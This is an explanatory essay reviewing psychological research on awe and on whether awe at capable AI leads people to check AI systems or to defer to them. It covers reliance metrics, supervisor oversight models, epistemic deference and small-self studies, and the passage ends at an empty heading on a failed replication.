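# Does awe toward AI make people more cautious or more deferential?

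## What awe is, and how it differs from fear, surprise and admiration

Awe is the emotion people feel before something so vast that they cannot fit it into what they already know. Mountains, symphonies, powerful leaders and, for some people, artificial intelligence (AI) can all inspire it. It is hard to predict whether that feeling makes people more careful with AI systems or more ready to accept what the systems say and do. According to the Greater Good Science Center's *The Science of Awe* (2018), a review of the psychological research, the English word comes from older words for dread, especially before a god, and later came to mean reverence before a supreme authority. People who dread a powerful thing have reason to watch it closely, but those who revere it may see no need to. Awe also makes people feel that they need to revise their understanding of the world, which they can do by investigating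 what inspired the awe or by accepting what it tells them.

### Vastness and the need for accommodation

Most psychological research on awe starts from a definition that Dacher Keltner and Jonathan Haidt proposed in *Approaching awe, a moral, spiritual, and aesthetic emotion* (2003). They argued that every clear case of awe involves two appraisals, or quick judgements about a situation that give rise to an emotion: perceived vastness and a need for accommodation.

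Something is vast in this sense when a person experiences it as much larger than themselves or anything they ordinarily encounter. It can be physically large, like the 350-foot tree that Keltner (2024) gives as an example in *FROM THE PAGE*. But a theory can also be vast in what it explains, and a person can be vast in prestige or authority. Experiments by Paul Piff and colleagues, described by the Greater Good Science Center, show that vastness and physical size are only loosely related. People who looked up into a grove of towering eucalyptus trees felt awe, while people who looked up at a tall building did not. People also felt awe when they watched a slow-motion film of something small, coloured water dripping into a bowl of milk.

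The term "accommodation" comes from the developmental psychologist Jean Piaget. People usually assimilate what they meet, fitting it into categories they already have. When that fails, they have to accommodate it by changing the categories. Taylor and Uchida, in *Awe or horror*, illustrate the difference with the attacks of September 11, 2001. After the first plane hit the World Trade Center, people took it for an accident, which fitted what they knew about air crashes. The second plane ruled out an accident and forced them to revise their idea of what could happen. The need for accommodation is the felt need to make such a revision. People can feel this need without managing to revise their categories, which Keltner and Haidt thought might explain why awe is sometimes terrifying and sometimes enlightening.

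### Surprise, wonder and admiration

A person who walks in on their own surprise party has to reinterpret earlier events, such as the bags of ice in the freezer and their spouse's invented work function. They feel surprise but not awe, because nothing about the party is vast. *Awe in Childhood* adds that curiosity, interest and confusion also involve restructuring what one knows, so this restructuring, called accommodation, may not be what distinguishes awe from them. On that view, vastness is the main difference.

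Wonder is harder to distinguish from awe, and researchers disagree about whether to separate the two. Paul Ekman and Daniel Cordaro use "awe" only for wonder mixed with fear, while most of the studies in the Greater Good Science Center's review would count wonder as awe with or without fear. One study in the review compared the words people used to describe each. Descriptions of awe contained more words about perception, such as "saw" and "heard", while descriptions of wonder contained more words about reasoning and doubt, such as "because" and "perhaps". If the difference is real, a person in awe of an AI system is mainly perceiving it, while a person who wonders at it is trying to understand it, which sounds closer to checking. However, word counts are weak evidence for this.

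*Witnessing excellence in action* (Algoe and Haidt, 2009) groups admiration with gratitude and elevation (the warm feeling of having watched someone do good) as emotions that other people's exemplary actions arouse. One can admire a fine pianist while understanding how years of practice lead to such playing. Keltner and Haidt expected admiration and awe to occur together when an ability is exceptional enough, so the two differ in degree. When Keltner and Yang Bai collected 2,600 stories of awe from 26 countries, the most common subject was other people's courage, kindness, strength or overcoming of hardship. Software can match exceptional ability, but few people would credit it with the courage described in such stories.

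### Fear, horror and threat-based awe

Fear requires only danger. A dog baring its teeth frightens people even though it is neither vast nor puzzling. Awe can also involve danger. Keltner and Haidt listed threat as one of five further appraisals that affect how awe feels, along with beauty, exceptional ability, virtue and the supernatural.

In *The dark side of the sublime* (2017), Amie Gordon, Jennifer Stellar and colleagues asked whether threat produces a distinct variant of awe, which they called threat-based awe. In one of their studies, people described an experience of intense awe, and roughly 21% of the experiences involved threat, according to the Greater Good Science Center. Some people recalled September 11 or the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, and one described crawling to the edge of a mountain ledge 2,000 feet above a lake. These experiences fell into much the same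 broad categories as positive awe (nature, religion, social events), but people felt differently during them. According to the summary in *Facilitative effect of awe on cooperation*, negative awe went with more fear and anxiety, less sense of personal control, and a stronger sense that the situation was in control.

Chaudhury, Garg and Jiang (2022), in *The Curious Case of Threat-Awe*, argue that threat-awe is a mixed emotion rather than a negative subtype of awe, and an experiment with film clips gives them some support. In *Influence of Positive and Threatened Awe on the Attitude Toward Norm Violations*, two groups of 24 people rated their feelings with two Japanese words for awe, *ike*, which is nearer to reverence, and *ifu*, which is nearer to dread. Both threatening and positive clips raised both feelings, though dread was stronger after the threatening ones. Threatening clips raised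 *ifu* from 1.17 to 5.54 and *ike* from 1.75 to 3.75. Positive clips raised *ike* from 2.42 to 4.92 and *ifu* from 1.38 to 4.25.

Some researchers treat horror as a form of awe because it also follows events that people cannot reconcile with their beliefs. Taylor and Uchida think this is a mistake. In their first study, 188 American adults recalled an experience of either awe or horror and rated it on nine appraisals, and the two emotions differed on eight of them. People recalling horror reported less certainty and less control over events, expected more effort and obstacles, and held other people more responsible. Part of this difference came from the instructions, which told one group that horror involves harm or damage and the other that awe involves something amazing or sublime.

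The second study avoids that problem because it gave people no definitions. Each of 134 participants recalled one experience of awe, one of horror and one of contentment. Harm, death or threat appeared in 86.9% of the horror memories and 10.4% of the awe memories. Of the few awe memories that included them, 69% also contained something good, such as a dying person's positive attitude, while none of the horror memories did. Both studies rest on memory and on Americans' understanding of two English words, but wording is unlikely to explain such a large contrast.

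Taylor and Uchida also draw on older philosophical and psychological writing to argue that the fear in awe includes respect for power, whereas horror involves rejecting its object as abhorrent. Two people equally frightened by an AI system might therefore want different things done about it. This is a conjecture, since neither study asked people what they wanted to do.

Their results also pose a problem for the 2003 definition. Awe involved more shock than contentment did, though much less than horror. Awe and contentment did not differ on a measure of confusion at having one's beliefs contradicted, and people in awe were often amazed at something that agreed with what they already believed. Similarly, in an experiment by Alice Chirico and colleagues, described in the Greater Good Science Center's review, a virtual scene of snowy mountains produced more awe than a forest or a view of Earth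 from space, but no greater need for accommodation. Vastness therefore seems to be the better supported part of the definition. It also follows that awe at an AI system need not challenge anyone's opinions, and may confirm an enthusiast's enthusiasm.

### How researchers produce and measure awe

In experiments, researchers use an awe induction, a procedure meant to make people feel awe. The most common are asking people to write about a time they felt awe and showing them a film of grand scenery. Others include short stories, visits to tall trees and virtual reality. Chirico and colleagues found that immersive 360-degree video produced more intense awe than ordinary video. But the failed replications in *A series of replication attempts of experimental awe-induction effects* raise doubts about how much effect some inductions have.

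Measuring the result has its own trouble. The obvious question, "did you feel awe?", assumes that participants and psychologists mean the same thing by the word. Yaden, Kaufman and colleagues (2018), in *The development of the Awe Experience Scale (AWE-S)*, set out to measure awe without naming it. They had 501 people write about a recent moment of intense awe and then rate 61 statements about it on a seven-point scale. Statistical analysis sorted the answers into six groups, and the researchers kept the five best statements from each:

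- altered sense of time
- self-diminishment, or the small self, which Edwards (2025), in *Small but still significant*, found does not amount to feeling insignificant
- connectedness
- perceived vastness
- physical sensations, such as chills
- need for accommodation

A further study with 636 people confirmed the six-part structure, though the fit was acceptable, not close. Only two of the six parts come from the original definition, so a person who felt chills and slowed time could score fairly high on the whole scale without finding anything very vast. A study of awe at AI would be more informative if it reported the parts separately.

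The Awe Experience Scale measures awe as a state, or how a person feels on one occasion. Other studies measure it as a disposition, or how readily a person feels awe in everyday life. They usually use six statements from the Dispositional Positive Emotion Scales, including "I often feel awe" and "I see beauty all around me." Statements about natural beauty don't reveal much about who will feel awe toward a machine. And if people with a strong disposition to awe trusted AI more, their openness to new experience might explain it, since openness tends to go with awe. An experiment that makes some people feel awe and not others can show whether the feeling itself changes anything.

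Awe can also be either incidental or integral to a judgement. If a woman watches a film about the Himalayas and then decides whether to follow an AI system's advice on her savings, any awe she feels from the film is incidental, because the mountains have nothing to do with the advice. If the system's own brilliance awes her, the awe is integral. Films and memories of nature are easy to standardise, but they produce incidental awe whenever the next task concerns something else. Public debate about AI is mostly about integral awe, which is harder to study because people tend to be in awe of very capable systems, and those systems deserve more trust anyway. To isolate the effect of awe, an experimenter has to vary how awed people feel while keeping the system's actual performance, and what people know of it, the same.

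### Four cases from AI

Applying Keltner and Haidt's definition to machines takes some interpretation, because they did not write it for that purpose. Researchers who study people's speech during therapy with the psychedelic drug psilocybin face a similar task, and *Developing Methods for Observing Awe Narration in Psilocybin-Assisted Therapy* sets out working rules. Coders mark vastness when a speaker describes something as physically, socially or conceptually much larger than the self. They mark a need for accommodation when the speaker suggests that something has violated their normal understanding of the world.

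By these rules, a chess program that beats everyone is vast, since its play is far beyond any human's, but it mostly doesn't require accommodation. Programs have beaten world champions since the 1990s, so someone who grew up knowing this has nothing to revise and feels something closer to admiration, if anything. A grandmaster who watches the program win with a move they were trained to consider bad does have something to revise, and may well be awed.

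A reader who believes that only someone who has grieved can write well about grief will have to reconsider after reading a chatbot's moving poem on the subject. But a twelve-line poem is not vast, so on a strict reading the reader feels surprise, with some pleasure in the poem's beauty, rather than awe. *Developing a short form of the Awe Experience Scale (AWE-SF)* allows for things that are vast only relative to a person's own life, such as seeing one's child walk for the first time, and a poem that touched on the reader's own loss might qualify. The reader might also think of the mass of human writing behind those twelve lines, which is vast by any standard.

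A machine proof of a famous conjecture meets both parts of the definition, at least for mathematicians, who can see how far the result reaches and may have thought such work beyond a computer. Other people have to judge its vastness by the fame of the problem. They also hear about it as news, and people seldom mention ideas when they recall being awed. In the memories studied in *Strengthened social ties in disasters*, ideas were the source of 7 cases of positive awe and 6 of threat-based awe, compared with 159 and 184 for nature. Expectations also matter. *The unaffordable and the sublime* describes an experiment with simulated views from space in which strongly religious people experienced less awe, possibly because their beliefs could already accommodate what they saw. Someone who has long expected machines to overtake mathematicians may likewise feel less awe at the proof.

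A report that an AI broke into a computer network is the hardest case to classify. How vast the AI's power seems depends on how large and well defended the network was. The need for accommodation depends on whether the reader had assumed that software stays where people put it. A reader who perceives vastness, needs accommodation and feels powerless is experiencing threat-based awe, while one who worries only about a stolen password is simply afraid. Taylor and Uchida's second study suggests that news of this sort is more likely to cause horror than awe, because second-hand information often triggered horror in their participants and seldom triggered awe. The response would also depend heavily on the damage. An intrusion that destroyed a hospital's records would horrify most readers, while one that harmed nobody and took extraordinary skill would be more likely to inspire awe.

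## What counts as caution and what counts as deference

Someone who reads that an AI system broke into a computer network might call for stricter laws on AI and, the same evening, let a chatbot fill in their tax return without checking a line of it. As a citizen this person is cautious about AI, and as a user they are careless with it. A researcher who measured only one of these responses would get the wrong idea of the other. At least five things need separate names:

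- Worry is the fear or expectation that AI will do harm.
- Stated trust is what people report when a researcher asks how far they would depend on a system.
- Reliance is acting on an AI system's output, whatever one says about trusting it.
- Deference is accepting a source's judgement in place of one's own because one takes the source to be superior.
- Support for oversight is wanting somebody, such as a regulator or an employer, to check or limit AI systems.

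Caution means trying to check or limit a system, or supporting others who do. Worry alone is not caution, because a worried person may do nothing. Deference is only one reason people rely on a system. A clerk who uses an AI system's figures because her manager insists is relying on the system, but she may think her own figures are better.

### Fear, trust and use can come apart

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that what people say about AI and what they do with it can differ in either direction. Some people say they trust a system but do not use it, perhaps because new technology makes them anxious or the risks seem high. Others use systems they say they distrust. In one study across several cultures, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but they revised their moral judgements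 by similar amounts after hearing from either. Consumer researchers have also found groups who both fear AI more and want it more than other people do.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because it was easy to reach and they could ask it things without embarrassment. One student, who knew that AI makes mistakes, said, "I use it way more than I probably should."

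*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that people can rate an AI assistant as unreliable and still follow its advice. In the experiment, 123 undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant and could change their answers. For one group, the assistant argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after every one. These students later rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet it persuaded them on the fifth question 61% of the time. They could have used its record of errors by choosing the opposite of what it recommended, but most did not.

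The students had felt especially unsure about the fifth question. In a later experiment, Jones and colleagues used questions that participants had answered correctly and with confidence, and an assistant with the same bad record persuaded only 21% of them. When participants received no feedback about the correct answers, however, the assistant's record had no detectable effect on whether they followed it. In one of these experiments, participants noticed that the bad assistant made more errors than the good one but followed it just as readily.

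Stated trust predicts reliance to some extent. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed an AI system's recommendations more often. The correlation was 0.425, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. A person's general propensity to trust seems to matter less. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies had found that it did not predict reliance on AI assistance. An experiment showing that awe raised people's stated trust in AI would therefore not establish how much more they would rely on it.

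People can also be impressed by a system and still want to restrict it. Everett and colleagues distinguish trust in a system's performance from trust in its morality. For example, autonomous weapons could be more efficient than human soldiers, but people strongly disapprove of using them in military strikes, largely because they see the weapons as less moral. People can also refuse to use AI for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, a survey of economic experiments, notes that some people resist AI on principle, out of concern for human agency or dignity.

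Caution is hard to observe. Researchers can count how often users question a chatbot's answers in conversation records, but according to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), such records mostly leave out what users privately believe and later decide. A user who types "are you sure?" and then accepts the reply appears more careful in the record than one who says nothing and checks the answer in a textbook.

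### Measuring reliance

When a task has correct answers, researchers can measure two kinds of mistake. Over-reliance is the share of an AI system's wrong outputs that a person accepts, and under-reliance is the share of its right outputs that the person rejects. Neither figure means much alone, since a person who rejects every output has zero over-reliance.

These definitions can count a decision as over-reliance even when the AI didn't change it. For example, if a doctor decides that a mole is harmless and an AI system wrongly agrees, the doctor is counted as over-relying on the AI just for keeping the original answer. Some researchers therefore count only the cases in which a person's first answer differed from the AI's. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Ten used the simple definitions, ten used the stricter kind, and two scored whether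 the AI's influence had helped or harmed the final decision. Experiments that use different definitions can report different amounts of over-reliance for the same behaviour.

For numerical estimates, researchers use a measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Imagine a builder expects a job to take 40 days. An AI system advises 60, and the builder settles on 55. The builder has moved 15 of the 20 days towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and a weight of 1 means adopting it completely.

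The weight also indicates how good people think the advice is compared with their own estimate. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) models people as weighting the advice and their own estimate by how precise they believe each to be. A person who gives advice a weight of *w* therefore treats it as *w*/(1 − *w*) times as precise as their own estimate. For the builder, whose weight is 0.75, the advice counts as three times as precise. This ratio grows without limit as the weight approaches 1. A person who adopts the advice completely is therefore treating their own estimate as worthless, which is the most extreme form of deference if they do it because they believe the adviser is superior.

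People usually give advice less weight than this. Studies of advice-taking typically report a mean of about 0.3, according to *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) combined 129 datasets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. Impressive descriptions of AI might likewise lead people to give its advice more weight.

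The right weight depends on the adviser. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives 0.5 as a generally rational weight for well-intentioned, independent advice. That makes sense when the adviser is about as accurate as the person being advised, but a much better adviser deserves more weight. Averages can also mislead, because a mean of 0.3 could come from ten people who each moved 30% of the way to the advice, or from seven who ignored it and three who deferred completely by adopting it outright. The measure also behaves oddly when the advice is close to the first estimate. Someone who starts at 59, hears 60 and settles on 62 gets a weight of 3, while someone whose first estimate equals the advice has no defined weight, because the formula divides by zero.

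### Three supervisors

Suppose an AI system produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong, and three supervisors each decide which to accept. Supervisor A accepts everything. Supervisor B distrusts the system and rejects 40 outputs at random. Supervisor C looks for signs of error and rejects 10 outputs, 8 of which are wrong. B's results below are the averages expected from random choice.

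| Supervisor | Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | Right outputs rejected (of 90) | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| B | 4 | 36 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 8 | 2 | 20% | about 2% |

B distrusts the system far more than C does but catches half as many errors. B would probably still look like the most careful of the three on a questionnaire about trust, or in a count of how often each supervisor agreed with the AI. A agreed 100% of the time, C 90% and B 60%, so by that count C looks much more like A than like B.

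Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, can separate B's distrust from C's skill. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to checking AI-assisted work. Let *H* be the share of wrong outputs that a supervisor rejects and *F* the share of right outputs that the supervisor rejects. Two quantities then describe the supervisor:

sensitivity = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

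criterion = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations. Sensitivity is the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence of error the supervisor requires before rejecting an output, so a higher criterion means fewer rejections. B rejects 40% of both right and wrong outputs, which gives a sensitivity of zero and a criterion of 0.25. C has a sensitivity of about 2.85 and a higher criterion, 0.58. The formulas give no finite values for A, who never rejects anything. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that researchers who look only at accuracy and agreement can miss changes in the criterion.

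B may be a worse supervisor than A. Compared with A, B catches 4 more errors but throws out 36 good outputs. That is worthwhile only if missing an error is more than nine times as bad as rejecting a good output, which may well be true if the system controls a nuclear plant. But then B should reject everything, because if rejecting 40 outputs at random is worthwhile, rejecting the rest is too. The best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful each kind of mistake is, so a supervisor should be quicker to reject when errors are frequent or dangerous.

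Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, call oversight effective when it reliably reduces the risks of using a system. That takes more than a vigilant person. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring and intervention. Monitoring well requires clues to errors that supervisors can see in time, and intervening requires the authority and means to stop or change what the system does. If C's employer ignored every rejection, for example, C's skill would not reduce the risk of harm.

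Awe could change a supervisor's criterion, sensitivity or both. If awe made A nervous enough to reject outputs at random, A would behave like B. If it made A curious about how the system fails, A might come to behave like C. If an experiment recorded only how often people rejected the AI's advice, researchers could mistake one change for the other.

### When deference is justified

A's policy may be reasonable. Suppose A would be right in only 70 of the 100 cases when working alone, and cannot tell which of the AI's outputs are wrong. A is right 90 times by accepting every output. If A used their own answer in a random quarter of cases, the expected score would fall to 85. Philosophers call this the track-record argument. Some conclude from it that when an authority is reliably better than you, you should replace your own reasons with its judgement instead of weighing the two together.

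Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks replacement goes too far, especially with AI. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, and its users may assume that it has already considered everything they know. It also shows none of the hesitation that might warn them of a mistake. A doctor who drops their own reasoning in favour of an unexplained diagnosis is left with no grounds for the diagnosis at all. Lange would have people treat a reliable system's output as a strong reason to weigh with their others. They should defer by default, but withhold or reconsider deference in any of four circumstances:

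- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

In routine cases this leads to the same answer as replacement, but people who keep their own reasons in mind can use them to notice a problem. Lange thought in 2025 that few AI systems met the standard, which requires continuing checks on reliability as well as accuracy. Systems have become much more capable since then, but that does not provide the checks.

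The disagreement depends largely on whether people can recognise the exceptions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that they can. It analysed more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI disagreed with someone and was right, people switched to its answer only 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time. Mostly they stuck to their first judgement either way. Since the AI was right in about 21 of every 34 disagreements, these averages imply that people would have been right 21 times, instead of about 17 or 18, if they had always accepted its answer.

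These people tended to rely too little on the advice, whereas the students who talked to an AI assistant were easy to sway. The form of the advice may explain part of the difference. When Jones and colleagues replaced the conversation with a bare statement of the AI's answer, it persuaded 25% of people, compared with 67% for an assistant with a perfect record. Most of the advice that Berger and colleagues studied was similarly brief, such as a label or a probability.

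Berger and colleagues recommend a procedure in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI system answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides. This was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. However, it requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, and it did worse on the cases where the AI was wrong. The results suggest that independent judgement can be worth keeping even when the AI is more accurate.

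It would also be unfair to blame the supervisor for every accepted error. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that the usual definition of over-reliance depends on hindsight. They say a person over-relies only if they follow the AI more often than an ideal decision-maker with the same information would. They distinguish losses caused by following the AI too often or too seldom from losses caused by misjudging when to follow it. A did nothing wrong in accepting the 10 errors if nothing available to A gave any sign of them, but A relied too much if A could easily have run C's checks.

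The reason for deferring matters too. Irlenbusch cites a proposal by Jacovi and colleagues that trust is warranted only when a system's actual trustworthiness causes it. To apply this test to awe, one can ask whether a person would defer just as much to an equally impressive but less reliable system. If so, their deference is unwarranted even when the system happens to be right. Awe may still be informative, because impressive feats are often evidence of ability. A mathematician who is in awe of a machine's proof has good reason to take its next proof seriously, but much less reason to follow its medical advice.

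### Two arguments about awe

Both of the following arguments start from the claim that capable AI evokes awe. The argument for deference runs:

1. Capable AI evokes awe.
2. Awe lowers people's confidence in their own judgement.
3. People with less confidence in their own judgement accept more of what an AI system tells them, whether or not it is right.
4. Therefore, awe at capable AI weakens oversight.

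The argument for caution runs:

1. Capable AI evokes awe.
2. Awe shows people that their understanding is inadequate.
3. People who realise that they do not understand an AI system respond by examining or restraining it.
4. Therefore, awe at capable AI strengthens oversight.

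## The small self, and whether it leads people to accept advice from machines

The argument that awe makes people defer to AI depends on awe lowering their confidence in their own judgement. Much of the support for this idea comes from research on the small self, the feeling during awe that you and your concerns are small. A person who feels tiny under a night sky might also feel that their opinions count for little, and so accept a machine's advice more readily. There is reasonable evidence that awe makes people feel small, but hardly any that feeling small makes them doubt their judgement. The best-known experiments linking smallness to AI have mostly failed to replicate.

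### Awe and generosity

In *Awe, the Small Self, and Prosocial Behavior*, Piff, Dietze and colleagues (2015) tested whether awe makes people kinder by making them feel small. They reasoned that groups work better when their members are less absorbed in themselves, so an emotion that makes people feel smaller might help them share and cooperate. They ran a survey of 1,519 people and four experiments with a total of 559.

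In the survey, a nationally representative panel of American adults rated how readily they felt awe and six other positive emotions. Each person then received ten raffle tickets, which they could keep or share with a stranger who had none. On average, they gave away 4.24. People who were more prone to awe gave more, but the correlation was only 0.12, so differences in awe accounted for about 1.5% of the variation in giving. Once the researchers controlled for the other emotions and for age, gender and ethnicity, each extra point on the seven-point awe scale was associated with giving about a sixth of a ticket more, compared with about a quarter of a ticket for compassion.

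The experiments tested whether awe causes generosity. In the first, 75 people wrote about a natural scene that had awed them, an achievement they were proud of, or something ordinary they had done. They then rated how likely they were to do eight selfish things, such as keeping the extra money when a coffee-shop clerk gives change for $20 instead of $10. In the second, 254 students watched sweeping shots of mountains and canyons, funny clips of wild animals, or a man explaining how to build a kitchen countertop. Each student then divided ten raffle points between themselves and a stranger.

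The third experiment tested whether awe had to be pleasant, or come from nature, to have this effect. Its 100 participants watched footage of tornadoes and volcanoes, the slow-motion film of coloured water and milk, or the countertop video. They then made nine hypothetical choices about dividing points with someone else, each with an equal split as one option. In the last experiment, 90 students spent a minute looking up at the eucalyptus grove or the building near it. An experimenter then dropped a box of pens, pretending it was an accident.

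| Source of awe | What the researchers measured | After awe | Without awe | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written memory | Ethical choices (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.24 | 3.60 (pride), 3.60 (ordinary event) | about 0.55 |
| Nature film | Points given away (of 10) | 5.21 | 4.50 (funny film), 4.31 (countertop) | about 0.3 |
| Threatening or slow-motion film | Equal splits chosen (of 9) | 6.33 (threatening), 5.91 (slow motion) | 3.87 (countertop) | about 0.55 |
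| Tall trees | Pens picked up (of 11) | 7.70 | 7.02 (building) | 0.45 |

Piff and colleagues reported the last figure, and the other three follow from their means and standard deviations. The trees had a larger effect on entitlement. Students who had looked at the trees thought they deserved $3.57 for taking part, compared with $5.74 among those who had looked at the building, a difference of 0.86 standard deviations. But the four experiments had only 519 usable participants in total, and some later attempts to reproduce effects of this kind have failed.

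In the first three experiments, people also rated how small they felt. Those who felt smaller tended to be more generous or more ethical, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.30, and in statistical models the small self accounted for much of awe's effect. This is limited evidence that feeling small caused the difference, because the researchers varied awe without varying smallness separately. If awe also made people feel closer to others, and closeness made them generous, smallness could accompany generosity without causing it.

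### Four ways to feel small

"Feeling small" can mean at least four things:

- feeling small in size, as a hiker might at the foot of a cliff
- feeling insignificant, as if one's life did not matter
- attending less to oneself, for example by forgetting about an overdue bill
- doubting one's judgement, or thinking that one's answer to a question is probably wrong

Only doubt about one's own judgement is directly relevant to deference, and feeling small need not produce it. For example, a radiologist on holiday in the Alps may feel tiny and forget about her mortgage while remaining just as confident that she can read an X-ray.

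The longest measure that Piff and colleagues used had ten statements. One of them, "I feel small or insignificant," combined two of these meanings. Others were about everyday concerns seeming trivial, and half were about the presence of something vast. None was about how far people trusted their own judgement. The experiment with written memories used only one statement, about sensing "something greater than myself", and a person could agree with it without feeling diminished.

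Edwards separated size from significance by having people rate both before and after feeling awe. In one experiment, 228 students watched a film of either the Northern Lights or newsreaders making mistakes. They adjusted the size of a figure representing themselves and a circle representing the world around them. Those who watched the Northern Lights made the figure smaller, by about a third of a standard deviation, and the circle larger. Yet they also felt slightly more significant than before. So did the newsreader group, which ended up feeling more significant than the awe group.

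A second experiment, with 603 adults, casts doubt on some earlier evidence that awe makes people feel small. People who wrote about an awe-inspiring experience felt no smaller than before, while people who wrote about their past week felt larger. If Edwards had measured both groups only at the end, awe would have seemed to make people feel smaller. Piff and colleagues measured smallness only at the end, so their results from written memories may partly reflect changes in the comparison groups.

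Edwards also found that awe did not affect self-esteem or self-certainty. Self-certainty differs from confidence in a particular answer, but if awe made people doubt their judgement in general, one might expect it to lower their self-certainty too.

The nearest thing to evidence of self-doubt is research on humility. In *Awe and Humility* (2018), Jennifer Stellar and colleagues reported that friends rated awe-prone people as more humble. People who had just felt awe also described their strengths and weaknesses in a more balanced way and gave outside forces more credit for their achievements. But a humble person need not defer to everyone. An accountant who admits she is weak on foreign tax law might take an AI system's advice on it and still trust herself on everything else, as a good supervisor should. She might also be humble enough to doubt her own impression that the system is reliable,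 and look up the law.

Awe might also make people kinder in ways that don't depend on feeling small. *Awe Promotes Perspective-Taking via Self-Transcendence* (2025) describes five studies in which awe was associated with, or increased, people's tendency to see things from someone else's point of view. Two of the studies also linked awe and perspective-taking to cooperation. The researchers favour self-transcendence, a sense of connection to something beyond oneself, as the explanation, and in one study it held even when they took the small self into account. If connection explains most of the effect, awe could make people generous without making them less sure of their opinions.

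Awe at AI could still cause more self-doubt than awe at scenery does. Piff and colleagues suggest that awe does little harm to people's self-worth because its object is often not a person, and so does not invite comparison. But a translator who is awed by an AI system's translations can easily compare them with her own, and may conclude that hers are worse. The comparison would then be the cause of her doubt, and she could make it without feeling awe.

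None of the small-self studies described above measured people's confidence in their answers or their acceptance of wrong advice. An experiment could measure both. Researchers would ask people questions, record how confident they are in their answers, make some of them feel awe, and then measure everyone's confidence again. An AI system would then offer advice that was sometimes wrong. If awe leads to deference through self-doubt, the awed group should become less confident and accept more of the wrong advice than the others.

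### What generosity implies for machines

Someone who gives a stranger five raffle tickets won't necessarily accept the stranger's opinion, since many people who are generous with money are stubborn in an argument. An AI system also has no use for raffle tickets, so generosity would have to affect how people treat it in some other way.

People who feel less entitled may ask for less. If a hospital uses an AI system to decide who sees a specialist first, a patient who thinks she deserves special attention will probably demand an explanation when it puts her last. Someone who has just spent a minute beneath giant eucalyptus trees might accept the same decision without one. Complaints are one of the ordinary checks on AI systems, and awe would then weaken that check.

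However, supervisors usually check AI systems for the benefit of other people. Suppose a bank employee reviews an AI system's decisions to refuse loans. Each refusal takes her twenty minutes to check, and she could go home early by approving the whole batch of refusals unread. That would be rather like keeping the coffee-shop clerk's extra money, which people said they were less likely to do after recalling awe. Generosity, like seeing things from the applicants' point of view, would give her a reason to read their files and so make her oversight stronger.

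She might also be generous toward the AI system and excuse its mistakes, especially if she thinks of it as a colleague. Piff and colleagues did not measure generosity toward machines, so their results cannot show which of these effects would be larger. The results also give no particular reason to expect that awe makes people defer to machines.

### Thinking about God

The most direct attempt to connect smallness with AI came from research on religion. Karataş and Cutright (2023), in *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, reported eight preregistered experiments, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance, with 2,462 people. The choices ranged from films and food to mutual funds and dental procedures. People who had been thinking about God relied less on human recommendations and were more willing to consider an AI system's.

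*Research Suggests Thinking About God Makes People More Likely to Trust AI*, an article from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, describes some of the study methods. In one experiment, participants wrote about what God meant to them. In another, the researchers played either music that evoked God or secular music in a dental clinic's waiting room.

Two of the experiments tested the explanation that thinking about God makes people feel small, which makes them recognise that humans are fallible and so find human recommendations less appealing. A further experiment found no support for a rival explanation, that AI benefits from seeming as mysterious as God. Karataş and Cutright also analysed data on 53,563 people in 21 countries and found a matching pattern in the use of robo-advisors (automated services for managing investments). These data are weaker evidence than the experiments because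 national differences in wealth or banking could affect them.

Cutright connected the findings to awe, telling the business school that "awe for the divine" makes people feel small and fallible. She suggested that companies could make customers more open to AI recommendations by subtly reminding them of human smallness, including with "other awe-inducing stimuli". If that worked, a bank could make its automated adviser more persuasive without improving the advice, for example by putting a picture of a galaxy behind it.

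Even if the results are right, they do not show that people defer to AI. Participants chose between a human's recommendation and a machine's, and someone who prefers an algorithm's film suggestions to a friend's has not given up their own taste. Cutright herself said that thinking about God brought people's preferences closer to 50/50 but did not make them prefer AI. Thoughts of God can also bring comfort or guilt rather than awe. People who reflect on human fallibility could just as well remember that fallible humans built the AI.

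### The failed replication

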